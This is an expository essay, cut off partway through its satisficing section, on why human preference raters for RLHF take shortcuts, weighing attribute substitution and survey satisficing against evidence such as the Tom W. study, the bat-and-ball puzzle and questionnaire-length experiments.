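# Attribute Substitution and Survey Satisficing as Explanations of Shortcuts by Preference Raters

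## What are preference raters asked to do, and how is it like answering a survey?

Companies pay preference raters to judge the responses of AI systems. Most often, a rater reads two responses to the same request and records which one is better, and this record is called a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to adjust language models, the programs behind chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method suits qualities that people recognize easily but struggle to write down as a rule, such as the clarity of an explanation. AI systems now produce many preference labels too, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that the leading developers still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage.

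Raters often seem to judge something other than the quality they were asked about, such as how long a response is, how confident it sounds, or which side of the screen it is on. Two theories that predate chatbots offer explanations. Attribute substitution, from the psychology of judgment, holds that people who face a hard question answer an easier one instead, usually without noticing. Survey satisficing, from research on questionnaires, holds that people settle for an acceptable answer to save effort. Whether either theory fits raters depends partly on what the rating task involves and how closely it resembles answering a survey.

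### From two responses to a reward model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the rating task behind about 40,000 labeled comparisons released by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA. The rater reads a conversation that ends in a user's request (the prompt), then two responses from different models. The rater picks one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, or marks that neither response is valid. The rater also writes a sentence or two justifying the choice. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not use an AI tool.

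Comparing two responses is more work than it sounds. Under the full guidelines, raters score each response on five qualities before ranking the two, and write up to 250 words on how helpful each response is. The average conversation is about 2,600 characters long and the average response about 1,700, so a typical pair involves reading roughly a thousand words.

Other projects word the question differently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale that included "about the same". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reproduces the instructions for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", and usually rank truthful and harmless above helpful, except when one response is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful,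 and the topic is not a high-stakes one. So raters may be asked to judge a single property, such as accuracy, or to give an overall verdict and weigh the properties themselves.

Suppose a user asks whether she owes US income tax on money her parents gave her. Answer A correctly says, in one sentence, that she does not. Answer B has five paragraphs, most of which give accurate details about the form a giver files for a large gift. But it wrongly concludes, in the same firm tone, that she owes income tax on part of the money. The rater is asked which answer is more accurate and chooses B.

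Before using that click to train a model, developers merge it with others. Wang and colleagues had three to five raters label each pair and kept the three labels that agreed most. They dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. The remaining labels had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which Wang and colleagues credit partly to this filtering. High agreement is good evidence that raters weren't guessing, but much weaker evidence that they didn't share a habit, because three raters who all favor the longer answer agree perfectly. Lambert explains that developers then commonly discard the strength of preference and keep only which response the raters chose and which they rejected. "Chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong.

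The developers then fit a reward model to the merged labels. This is usually a language model with one extra output, a single score *r* for any response to a given prompt. The standard version uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns two scores into the probability that a judge picks A over B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

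The probability that one response is chosen over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log *P*(chosen over rejected) over all pairs. The finished reward model can score responses that no rater saw, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

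### What the fit assumes about the rater

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models people as approximately maximizing reward, with the probability of choosing an option rising exponentially with its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula allows only for mistakes that become rarer as the gap in quality widens. It leaves out the position of the answers, the time of day, and the pairs the rater has already judged. Lambert notes that preferences may shift while a person labels many examples in a row, and that the standard treatment assumes the examples are independent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, disputing that every label reflects a preference.

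In the tax pair, the kind of mistake raters make matters more than the number of mistakes. Suppose that 90% of careful raters would pick A, and that half of all raters are not careful. If the careless half flip coins, A still wins 70% of the labels (half of 90% plus half of 50%). The fitted gap between the scores falls from about 2.2 to about 0.85, but A stays ahead. If the careless half always pick the longer answer, B, then A wins only 45%, and the reward model learns to score B higher. A habit tied to a visible feature of the text, such as length, teaches the model a different preference, which it will apply to other prompts because length is easy to detect anywhere.

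Some experimental evidence supports this worry, although it doesn't come from raters of text. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a program inferred the goals of artificial agents with known quirks, such as short-sightedness. When the program had the right model of the quirk, the quirk sometimes hurt the inference and sometimes helped it. When the program used the default assumption of noisy rationality instead, the inference got worse by much more than it had varied from one quirk to another. If that carries over to preference labels, finding out how raters arrive at their labels is more useful than counting how many they get wrong.

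### Six ways to arrive at the wrong label

The click on B could have come about in at least six ways:

- The rater judged carefully and erred. She searched, found a page on gift tax, and misread who has to pay it.
- She answered an easier question, perhaps "which of these sounds like an expert wrote it?", and took the result for a judgment of accuracy.
- She read too little. The first two paragraphs of B checked out, and she never reached the conclusion.
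- She guessed. She knew nothing about tax, the scale had no tie, and she had to click somewhere.
- She read "accurate" differently. B does contain more true statements than A, and on one understanding of the word that settles it.
- She likes fuller answers and reported that liking.

Answering an easier question, reading too little and guessing are shortcuts: they produce a label without the judgment the question asks for. The careful error and the unusual interpretation of "accurate" produce wrong labels, but they are not shortcuts. The liking for fuller answers is harder to classify.

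*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a rater can play. A rater may apply the designers' judgment to cases they have no time for; may give evidence about some fact, including what a community believes; or may have authority, as a member of a representative group, to decide how the system should behave. A question about the accuracy of a tax answer asks for evidence about a fact, so a label for B is an error even if the rater sincerely enjoyed its five paragraphs. If the question had been "which answer do you prefer?", the same liking could be what the developers wanted to learn. This limits any claim that raters take shortcuts, because a taste for long answers is a bias only when raters are asked a question that length does not answer. Many rating tasks ask for an overall preference, which leaves open whether length helps answer the question.

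### The four steps of answering

Survey researchers have a standard account of how people answer a question, with four steps: comprehension, retrieval, integration, and mapping the result onto one of the options offered. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, take this account from Tourangeau and colleagues and apply it to raters.

Comprehension means understanding the question and the options. Our rater has to decide whether "more accurate" refers to the conclusion or to the share of true statements, and the unusual reading of "accurate" arises at this step. She also has to understand two texts and the user's request they respond to, which is more than most survey respondents have to do.

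In a survey, retrieval means searching memory for relevant information. The rater needs to recall, or look up, who pays tax on a gift. If she has nothing to retrieve, the information about gift tax that comes to mind most easily is what she has just read in B, so she would be judging B's accuracy by B's own claims.

Integration means combining these judgments into a choice. One response is a correct sentence with no detail, and the other, B, gives several true details that lead to a false conclusion. The rater must decide that the one error outweighs the details. Even if she has done everything right up to this point, she can still go wrong by relying on her general impression of B instead of weighing the error against the details.

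In the mapping stage, the rater turns her judgment into one of the available answers. If she thinks A is right and B is wrong, she has to choose between "better" and "much better", and if she has no preference, she has to report a slight one. Survey respondents sometimes edit their answers at this stage to hide something sensitive. Raters have less to hide, but a rater who suspects she will be penalized for disagreeing with the others may choose the answer she expects them to choose.

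Respondents do not always go through the steps in order. Eckman and colleagues point out that the options can lead a person to reconsider what the question meant, and that people also skip steps, which is a form of satisficing.

### How far the comparison with surveys goes

A rating screen looks much like a web survey, with a prompt and a set of closed options, and both can ask for facts or opinions. Eckman and colleagues also say that both need answers that capture what the person judged and respondents who represent the relevant population. They expect future models to need feedback that is even more like opinion polling. But they are clear that labeling is not a survey, and the differences they list affect how much of the survey evidence applies to raters.

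A rating task repeats one question about new material, while a survey asks many different questions. Evidence on tired survey respondents may therefore understate what happens to a person on her two-hundredth pair. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, suggests this but gives no estimate. The evidence could also overstate the effect, since practice makes some people more accurate. The 2024 paper cites a study in which raters flagged fewer tweets as offensive or hateful as the session went on, but the study's design could not show why. Repetition also lets raters learn a rule of thumb, which survey respondents can rarely do. A rater who has noticed that the longer answer usually turns out better is not exactly careless when she applies that rule to the tax pair, though it leads her to the wrong choice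 there.

A survey also ends when the questions run out, whereas raters often continue until they choose to stop. Survey respondents who hurry finish sooner, and some even learn to answer "no" because "yes" triggers follow-up questions. Raters on piece rates who hurry get through more pairs and earn more money, while raters on an hourly wage gain neither an earlier finish nor more money. Raters also have more to lose, since projects like NVIDIA's remove people who perform badly. Remedies that work on respondents who want to finish may therefore do little for raters who want to continue, or may work better because raters can be removed. Open-ended work also makes fatigue harder to measure. If the most tired raters quit, those still working at the three-hundredth pair are not typical, and fatigue will look milder than it is.

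The deepest difference is that surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while rating tasks mostly ask about something outside the rater. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) express this in symbols in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. In a survey, the answer that person *i* gives on occasion *t* is that person's true value plus an error: $Y_{it} = \mu_i + \epsilon_{it}$. In labeling, the true value belongs to the item *j*, here the pair of tax answers: $Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt}$. A tax lawyer can therefore overrule our rater, but nobody can overrule a respondent about her own opinion. This makes ignorance a major source of error, one that survey research on memory and embarrassment covers less. But researchers can also check labels against a known answer, which they can seldom do with opinions.

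Chew and colleagues then split the error into item difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies, and momentary noise. The split is useful, but the same shortcut can be counted under different parts. If one rater always favors length, the habit shows up as her tendency, but if nearly all raters do, it shows up as item difficulty. Asking the same people twice can help measure momentary noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and favored the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". These figures suggest a good deal of momentary noise, though the group was very small. Repeated judgments would not reveal a shortcut that a rater uses every time, because a rater who picks the longer answer both times counts as consistent.

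When raters are asked for their overall preference, the correct answer depends partly on the rater, since two raters may each be right about what they like. Chew and colleagues show how much this matters, using a dataset in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another and reviewed their own labels two months later. Most of the variation in errors was between items when any departure from the consensus counted as an error, but almost all of it was between raters when only labels that raters themselves later rejected counted. Survey findings about opinions should therefore transfer better to "which do you prefer?" than to "which is more accurate?", and much of the evidence on raters mixes the two kinds of question.

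Pollsters and developers also use the answers differently. A pollster wants to know what share of a population lacks health insurance, and a small bias in that question makes one estimate slightly wrong. A developer uses the answers to find patterns that predict how raters would label new responses, then trains a language model to score well on those predictions. If raters have a slight, steady preference for long answers, the training rewards the model for writing longer ones.

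## What does attribute substitution claim, and how well is it supported?

In the early 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described several heuristics, or rules of thumb, that people use to judge how likely something is, but their 1974 review of that work did not define a heuristic. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, defined it in terms of attribute substitution. On their definition, a person judges by a heuristic when she sets out to assess one property of a thing, the target attribute, but instead assesses a related property that comes to mind more easily, the heuristic attribute.

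In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gives the example of a person estimating what share of long-distance relationships end within a year. She may go by how easily she can think of couples who split up quickly, and then report that as a percentage. The number looks like an estimate of a proportion, but it measures how easily examples came to her.

The definition excludes anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate toward it, because they are still judging the property they meant to judge. It includes some visual illusions. For example, when people are asked to compare the sizes on the page of two horses in a perspective drawing, they say the one drawn as farther away is larger, even if the two are identical. They are judging the size of the animals in the scene instead.

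### Three conditions

Kahneman and Frederick expect substitution under three conditions. First, the target attribute must be hard to access. People don't substitute when giving their own birthday, for example, because they can recall it directly. Second, a related attribute must come easily to mind, either because people register it automatically or because something has just drawn attention to it. Third, the person must not reject the substitute on reflection.

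The first two conditions depend on what Kahneman calls accessibility, the ease with which a thought comes to mind. People can see immediately how tall a tower of blocks is, but they have to calculate how much floor the blocks would cover if laid flat. When the blocks are already on the floor, the area is obvious and people have to work out how tall a tower they would make. Kahneman lists some properties that are accessible almost everywhere, including size, similarity, surprise, how good or bad something feels, and how easily the mind processes it. He admits that psychology has no general theory of what makes a thought accessible, but he suggests testing claims about particular cases by checking whether people take longer to judge the less accessible property and do worse at it while holding a string of digits in memory.

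For the third condition, Kahneman distinguishes quick, effortless intuition (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2), which monitors intuition but usually not very closely. So when substitution ends in error, System 1 has produced a wrong answer and System 2 has failed to correct it. In his example, a mountain's blurred outline is a good sign of distance in ordinary weather but a misleading one in haze. Observers know the day is hazy and could allow for it, but they mostly don't.

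Circumstances affect how often people make such corrections. Richard Nisbett and colleagues gave people problems with the same formal structure in different settings, and found that statistical reasoning was common for problems about games of chance and rare for problems about someone's personality. In another experiment Kahneman cites, people relied more on background frequencies when told to think like statisticians than when told to think like psychologists. People who substitute may therefore know the right rule but fail to apply it.

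### Tom W. and the logic of the test

Researchers can test whether people are answering a different question by putting that question to a separate group and seeing whether the answers match. Kahneman and Frederick call this the heuristic elicitation design. The best illustration is Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 study about an imaginary graduate student called Tom W.

Participants read a short sketch that described Tom as intelligent but uncreative, fond of order, prone to corny puns, and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many graduate students each field had (its base rate). A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers told the third group that a psychologist had written the sketch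 from tests of doubtful validity when Tom was at school.

Base rates matter because they affect how closely the sketch must fit a field. If the humanities had ten times as many students as library science, the sketch would have to fit a library science student more than ten times as well to make library science more likely. An unreliable sketch deserves little weight, so the likelihood rankings should have stayed close to the base rates. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to resemble students in the smaller fields, and the correlation between resemblance and base rate was −0.65 (correlations run from −1, for opposite orderings, to 1, for identical ones). Likelihood rankings based only on base rates would therefore have correlated negatively with resemblance. The actual correlation between likelihood and resemblance was 0.97.

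That figure leaves less room for base rates than it might, but it does leave some. Suppose people scored each field by adding its resemblance to *w* times its base rate, with both on the same scale. The correlation between their scores and resemblance alone would then be

$$r = \frac{1 - 0.65w}{\sqrt{1 - 1.3w + w^2}}$$

Weighting base rates and resemblance equally (*w* = 1) gives a correlation of only 0.42, so participants clearly did not use the two evenly. But *w* = 0.25 gives about 0.97, so they may have used base rates a little. It is therefore safer to say that they mostly judged resemblance than that they judged only resemblance.

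Each point in the comparison is a group mean, which can follow resemblance closely even if many members of the group do something else. Kahneman answers that the average ranks were widely spread, and that they would have bunched toward the middle of the scale if half the participants had ranked the fields haphazardly. Most participants therefore probably gave similar rankings, though this doesn't show that they all reached them in the same way.

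Kahneman and Tversky used the same design with Linda, whom they described as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Participants ranked eight descriptions of her present life, including "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". The second cannot be more probable than the first, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 89% of those who ranked the descriptions by probability put the second higher. So did 85% of those who ranked them by resemblance, for whom it was a reasonable answer. The two groups' average ranks had a correlation of 0.99.

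Perhaps these people took "probable" to mean something like "fitting" and answered the question as they understood it. Kahneman grants that this can happen, since someone asked which basketball team will probably win might reasonably take the question to be about which team is stronger. He finds it hard to believe, though, that educated people have a concept of probability that coincides exactly with similarity. That seems right, but it doesn't fully settle the matter. People reason more statistically when the problem explicitly mentions random sampling, and the mention might work either by reminding them of a rule they know or by changing what they think the question is.

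This design tests for substitution only when the two attributes favor different answers. In a study of twenty basketball games, judged probabilities of a home win had a correlation of 0.99 with ratings of the teams' relative strength. Stronger teams do win more often, so careful forecasters would have produced much the same result. In a study that Kahneman cites as evidence that people map a single feeling onto many scales, 37 public causes came out in nearly the same order whether people judged their importance, the donation they would make, their support for political action, or the satisfaction of giving. But an important cause may well deserve a bigger donation. Tom W. is better evidence than either study because Kahneman and Tversky designed the materials so that the two attributes conflicted.

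### Dating and happiness

Kahneman and Frederick extended the idea beyond probability, using a 1988 study by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz as one example. The survey asked college students how happy they were with their lives as a whole and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost unrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66. Kahneman's explanation is that thinking about dates produces a feeling about one's love life, which is still present when students answer the happiness question and serves as the heuristic attribute. He concluded that people often improvise substitutions like this.

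Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, interpret such results slightly differently. They argue that people have no stable inner level of well-being to report, and construct an answer on the spot from whatever information is accessible. A student who has just counted her dates might honestly try to judge her whole life but give dating too much weight, which isn't quite the same as answering a question about dating instead. A correlation of 0.66, which leaves more than half of the variation in happiness unexplained, fits either interpretation.

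The larger problem is that the effect may be smaller than it first appeared. In 2005 Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. According to Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, it showed that earlier questions have only a small effect on reports of well-being, with no consistent pattern across studies. He also writes that a few studies by Schwarz and Strack found strong order effects, while other researchers mostly find weak ones. Schimmack is a combative critic describing his own work, but others have found something similar. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* uses data from people who rated their lives repeatedly over periods of up to four years, and also more than once within a single interview. Topics raised during the interview had only small effects on the final rating.

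This is compatible with attribute substitution if most people already have a settled opinion of their lives, because they can then retrieve it and the first condition fails. But this explanation comes after the fact. Kahneman had treated the dating study as a sign that ad hoc substitution is common, and that conclusion now has much less support. The Tom W. result is not affected, because different people answered each question and the order could not matter.

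### Do people notice?

Kahneman describes substitution as a "silent process". The substitute answer is relevant to the task, it comes to mind with little effort, and people feel confident in it, so they have no particular reason to check. He adds that when people notice they have answered a different question, they adjust their answer or drop it.

Most research on this claim uses one arithmetic puzzle. People learn that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat's price is $1 more than the ball's, and they have to work out the price of the ball. The first answer that occurs to most of them is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Frederick found that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. Kahneman uses the puzzle to show how loosely people monitor their intuitions,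 while later researchers often treat it as a case of substitution, in which people drop the words "more than" and solve an easier problem where the bat costs $1.

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, compared the bat-and-ball puzzle with a control version that had the same form but didn't invite substitution. People who gave the wrong answer to the standard puzzle were less confident in it than in their answer to the control. De Neys and colleagues conclude that these people sensed their answer was questionable. Szollosi, Bago and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the determinants of confidence in the bat-and-ball problem*, note that several studies had found the same drop in confidence, and examine what might cause it. The drop shows that people felt some doubt about their wrong answer, but the doubt wasn't strong or specific enough to make them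 correct it.

Andrew Meyer and Frederick returned to the bat-and-ball puzzle in 2023 with 59 studies and 72,310 participants, and many of the studies tried to make people reconsider their answers. Nearly half of the online participants kept the answer of 10 cents after the researchers told them it was wrong, as the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd explains in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. In another experiment, Meyer and Frederick gave people the correct answer, and many still kept their own. Meyer describes a further experiment in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*. One group read that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and almost nobody thought the prices differed by $100. A second group worked out the prices in a puzzle of the usual kind, and most answered $100 and $10. When the researchers asked whether those prices differed by $100, three-quarters tried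 to argue that they did.

These results count against Kahneman's expectation that people who notice the discrepancy will revise their answers. They also complicate the idea that people are unaware of the process. Byrd reports that people often know well how they reached 10 cents, usually by subtracting $1 from $1.10. They fail to see that the subtraction answers a different question. A person can therefore know her method, and even feel a little uneasy about the result, without recognizing the substitution. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the original, that people seldom identify the substitution and that pointing out the error often doesn't help.

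How far this applies to cases like Tom W. is uncertain. Anyone can check the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a few seconds, but nobody can check Tom's field of study, so people have less reason to doubt their answer about him. Some researchers also deny that the puzzle involves substitution at all. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, a paper on how to tell intuition from analysis by the errors people make, suggests that people may be carrying out the wrong calculation without thinking about it. Intuitive estimates tend to vary, but nearly everyone who gets the puzzle wrong gives exactly the same number. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (2025) similarly treats the unchecked-intuition account as an oversimplification. If these researchers are right, the bat-and-ball studies are better evidence about how people defend a wrong answer than about attribute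 substitution.

### Is the theory too vague to test?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that terms like "representativeness" are too loose to count as explanations. Saying that a person judged by resemblance, for example, does not explain how she worked out the resemblance. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, contrast such "vague labels" with computational models of heuristics, which specify what information a person looks up, in what order, and when she stops. To decide which of two cities is larger, she might check clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is a national capital, and decide on the first clue that separates the two. This rule makes a definite prediction for every pair of cities, so a researcher can count how often the prediction is wrong.

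Kahneman concedes that the early definitions were vague, but thinks this did no harm because he and Tversky defined each heuristic well enough to study it. He is also surprised that critics passed over the Tom W. and Linda correlations, which came from tests of the representativeness account. If the likelihood rankings had followed the base rates, that account would have been wrong.

This defends particular claims well, but it doesn't protect the general theory. Kahneman writes that there is no finite list of heuristic attributes, so whatever people answer, someone can propose an attribute that would have produced it. Researchers can guard against this by naming the attribute in advance, having other people judge it, and choosing cases where it conflicts with the target attribute. Claims of substitution that skip these steps are open to Gigerenzer's complaint.

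### When the easy question is a good one

Gigerenzer and Brighton also object that heuristics are often accurate. They review cases in which people make better inferences by using less information, computation and time. This happens because a person who weighs many clues has to learn the weights from limited experience, and will partly learn accidents of the examples she has seen. Relying on one good clue avoids that error.

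Kahneman's account is mostly compatible with this. A heuristic attribute is by definition related to the target, and he says himself that blur is a good cue to distance. Substitution is a claim about how a person reaches a judgment, and the judgment may be right. Kahneman and Tversky concentrated on errors largely because errors reveal the process. When the air is neither hazy nor unusually clear, someone who judges distance by blur may give the same answer as someone who judges it carefully. The disagreement is mostly over how much to worry about substitution. Whether a given substitution does harm depends on how often the easy attribute and the target differ in the cases a person actually faces, and that can't be estimated from experiments like Tom W., which are designed to make them differ.

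### Substitution as a way to save effort

Shah and Oppenheimer, in *Heuristics made easy* (2008), propose that the main purpose of all heuristics is to reduce effort. They start from a demanding ideal, the weighted additive rule, in which a person choosing between options scores each one by

$$V = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is how well the option does on the *i*-th consideration and $w_i$ is how much that consideration matters. Someone choosing an apartment this way has to find out the rent, the noise and the commute for every apartment, decide how much each matters, multiply, add, and compare the totals. Shah and Oppenheimer derive their principles from the work this requires. People can look at fewer considerations, use information that is easier to obtain, simplify the weights, combine less of what they know, or consider fewer options. Judging a heuristic attribute in place of the target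 is then one way among several of making the information easier to obtain.

This makes the theory tidier but harder to distinguish from satisficing. If substitution is also a way of saving effort, the two theories may describe the same behavior in different words. One possible way to separate them is to ask whether people would do better if they tried harder, so experiments that raise the stakes matter to both.

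The bat-and-ball results give mixed evidence for attribute substitution. Time pressure greatly reduces the number of people who solve the puzzle, so solving it takes effort. But according to Meyer, encouraging people to take extra time has little effect, which suggests that those who fail stop because they accept their answer, not because they run out of time. Satisficing would produce the same behavior, since an online participant who keeps 10 cents after a warning may believe the answer or may just want to finish. Satisficing is a weaker explanation for the people who argued that $100 and $10 differ by $100, because conceding would have taken less work than arguing. It explains the perspective drawing even less well, because measuring the horses with a ruler corrects the answer without changing how they look.

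## What does survey satisficing claim, and how well is it supported?

Survey satisficing concerns how much work a person puts into answering a question, while attribute substitution concerns which question she ends up answering. The idea of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who thought economists were unrealistic in assuming that people compare all their options and take the best one. Simon argued that people lack the information and mental capacity to do this, so their rationality is bounded. In 1956 he proposed that they take the first option they find that is good enough, which he called satisficing, a combination of "satisfy" and "suffice". For example, a driver who satisfices takes the first parking space within an easy walk of the theater instead of looking for a closer one.

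Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to questionnaires. They point out that answering a survey takes a lot of mental effort and brings very little in return. Respondents have to count a year's doctor visits, give thoughtful opinions on one controversy after another, and sum up their emotional ups and downs as a point on a scale. Many start out willing, because they want to express themselves or help the government make better decisions. But Krosnick and Alwin suspect that these motives wear off early in the interview, and that respondents then become tired and impatient.

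Simon's driver has to walk from whatever parking space he accepts, so his standard can't fall too far, but a survey respondent's poor answer hurts only the researcher.

### Weak and strong satisficing

*Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (Krosnick, 1991) set out the full theory. It compares the way people answer with optimizing, which means carefully carrying out all four steps of answering (comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping). Suppose an interviewer reads out five problems and asks which one the city should deal with first. An optimizing respondent listens to all five, recalls what she knows about each, compares them, and names the one she thinks should come first.

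In weak satisficing, she goes through all four steps carelessly. She may recall one or two things about the first problem, decide that it sounds serious, and give the others little thought. In strong satisficing, she skips at least one step. The easiest to skip are retrieval and integration, since she has to hear the question and name an option to get through the interview. Her answer then looks reasonable but has little to do with what she thinks about the city.

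Krosnick, Narayan and Smith (1996), in *Satisficing in surveys*, propose that cues in the questions direct these shortcuts. This helps explain how one theory can predict several quite different habits, since the easiest way out depends on the kind of question. Krosnick's 1991 list has six signs of satisficing, of which he treats the first two as weak and the rest as strong:

- Picking the first acceptable option, which produces response-order effects. People who read a list tend to favor the options near the top (primacy), while people who hear one may favor the last options, which are freshest in memory (recency).
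- Agreeing regardless of content, or acquiescence. People tend to test a statement by looking for reasons why it might be true. A respondent who stops there never gets to the reasons against it.
- Non-differentiation. Faced with many items on one scale, the respondent finds a point that seems reasonable and uses it for nearly all of them.
- Endorsing the status quo. When a question about a policy includes the option of keeping things as they are, she can choose it without considering any change.
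- Saying "don't know" when she has an opinion or could form one. Survey researchers disagree about how often this option invites a shortcut and how often it records real ignorance.
- Answering at random, which Krosnick calls mental coin-flipping.

### Difficulty, ability and motivation

Krosnick argues that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase. He expresses this as a ratio:

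$$P(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1 \times \text{difficulty}}{(a_2 \times \text{ability}) \times (a_3 \times \text{motivation})}$$

The equation can't be literally true, because nothing keeps the right-hand side from exceeding 1, and a probability can't. The three weights also merge into a single constant, $a_1/(a_2 a_3)$, so no data could show how much each condition matters. The equation is more useful as a claim that the conditions' effects multiply. For example, if 4% of able respondents and 8% of less able respondents give the same rating throughout an easy set of items, and a harder set doubles the risk for everyone, the rates become 8% and 16%. The extra difficulty adds 4 percentage points among able respondents and 8 among the others. Krosnick allows that the effects might add instead, but thinks they more probably multiply.

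All three terms are broad, so researchers have to choose a proxy for each. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) shows which proxies they have used. It reviewed 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that compared the quality of answers between groups or conditions.

Difficulty can arise at any step. The wording may be obscure, the memory search may be long, the judgment may be complicated, or the options may not fit what the person thinks. Of the 78 articles that studied difficulty, 23 compared modes of interviewing, such as web and telephone, on the assumption that some are more demanding. Another 21 compared question formats.

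Ability covers general skill at thinking, knowledge of the topic, and whether the person already has an opinion to report. Of the 64 articles on ability, 36 measured it by the respondent's highest level of education and only 5 by a test of cognitive skills. Education is a loose measure of ability, because more educated people may also be more familiar with forms, be more interested in the topic, or hold different opinions.

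Motivation includes caring about the topic, believing the survey is worthwhile, and expecting to have to justify one's answers. It also includes fatigue, so 9 of the 57 articles on motivation used interview length. Only 4 studied incentives.

### Thirteen good qualities in a child

Krosnick and Alwin's own early test used the 1980 General Social Survey, in which interviewers visited 1,468 American adults. A random third of them rated thirteen qualities in a child, such as honesty, good manners and self-control, from "extremely important" to "not at all important". Krosnick and Alwin expected satisficing respondents to give all thirteen the same high rating.

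Almost 10% of respondents rated all thirteen items equally, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Altogether, about 42% gave the same rating to nine or more. People with more education spread their ratings more; the correlation between education and the variance of a person's ratings was 0.25. This fits the prediction about ability, but education accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people in how much they spread their ratings. The prediction about motivation failed, because Krosnick and Alwin assumed that parents would care more about the question than people without children, but parents did not differentiate their ratings any more.

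All thirteen qualities are good ones, though, so a person who rates them all extremely important may be answering honestly. Krosnick and Alwin accept that some of the variation reflects real preferences. To show that satisficing also mattered, they compared the ratings with earlier studies in which parents had ranked such qualities. In those studies, parents who put a high value on obedience and conformity tended to put a low value on self-direction. In the ratings, the correlation between the two values was only −0.12, but it strengthened to as much as −0.47 as Krosnick and Alwin removed more people who had given nearly uniform ratings. The link between education and valuing self-direction, also well known from the ranking studies, grew from 0.15 to 0.35 in size.

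The first of these changes is weaker evidence than it looks. People who give everything the same rating raise the correlations between items, so removing them lowers the correlations whether they were careless or sincere. Rankings aren't a neutral standard either, since moving one quality up the list means moving another down. The stronger link with education is more persuasive, because removing uniform raters doesn't so obviously produce it.

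### What happens late in a questionnaire

Experiments on questionnaire length give better evidence than comparisons between more and less educated people, because researchers can randomize when each person sees a question. Comparisons by education can't rule out other differences between the groups. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and randomized the order of the question blocks, so the same question came early for some respondents and late for others. When it came late, people answered faster, wrote less in reply to open-ended questions, and gave more uniform ratings to items in a grid. Revilla and Hoehne (2020), summarizing the experiment, report that people also left more of the late questions blank.

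Respondents may have answered faster because they had got used to the format, but declining motivation is a much better explanation for why their answers also became shorter and more uniform and why they left more questions blank. The experiment may understate the decline, because fewer people started the survey when it was announced as longer. *Surely Shorter is Better?*, which reviews earlier work on survey length, reports that 75% of those invited started the 10-minute version, 65% the 20-minute one and 62% the 30-minute one. Those who started the 30-minute version were probably more willing than average.

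The effect appears in telephone surveys as well as web surveys. *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length* (Roberts, Eva and colleagues, 2010) analyzed interviews of about 30, 45 or 60 minutes in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland, and found lower-quality answers to later questions.

It is less clear what happens to people who answer surveys repeatedly over months or years. They might become more skilled or learn which shortcuts work. Kraemer and colleagues report that only a few studies have followed the same people over time, and that the evidence is mixed.

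### What 141 articles found

The review gives the best overall picture. For each of Krosnick's conditions, most articles that studied it found a statistically significant effect on at least one sign of satisficing: 58 of 78 for difficulty (74%), 39 of 57 for motivation (68%) and 39 of 64 for ability (61%). But 32 of the 141 articles (23%) found no such effect for any condition.

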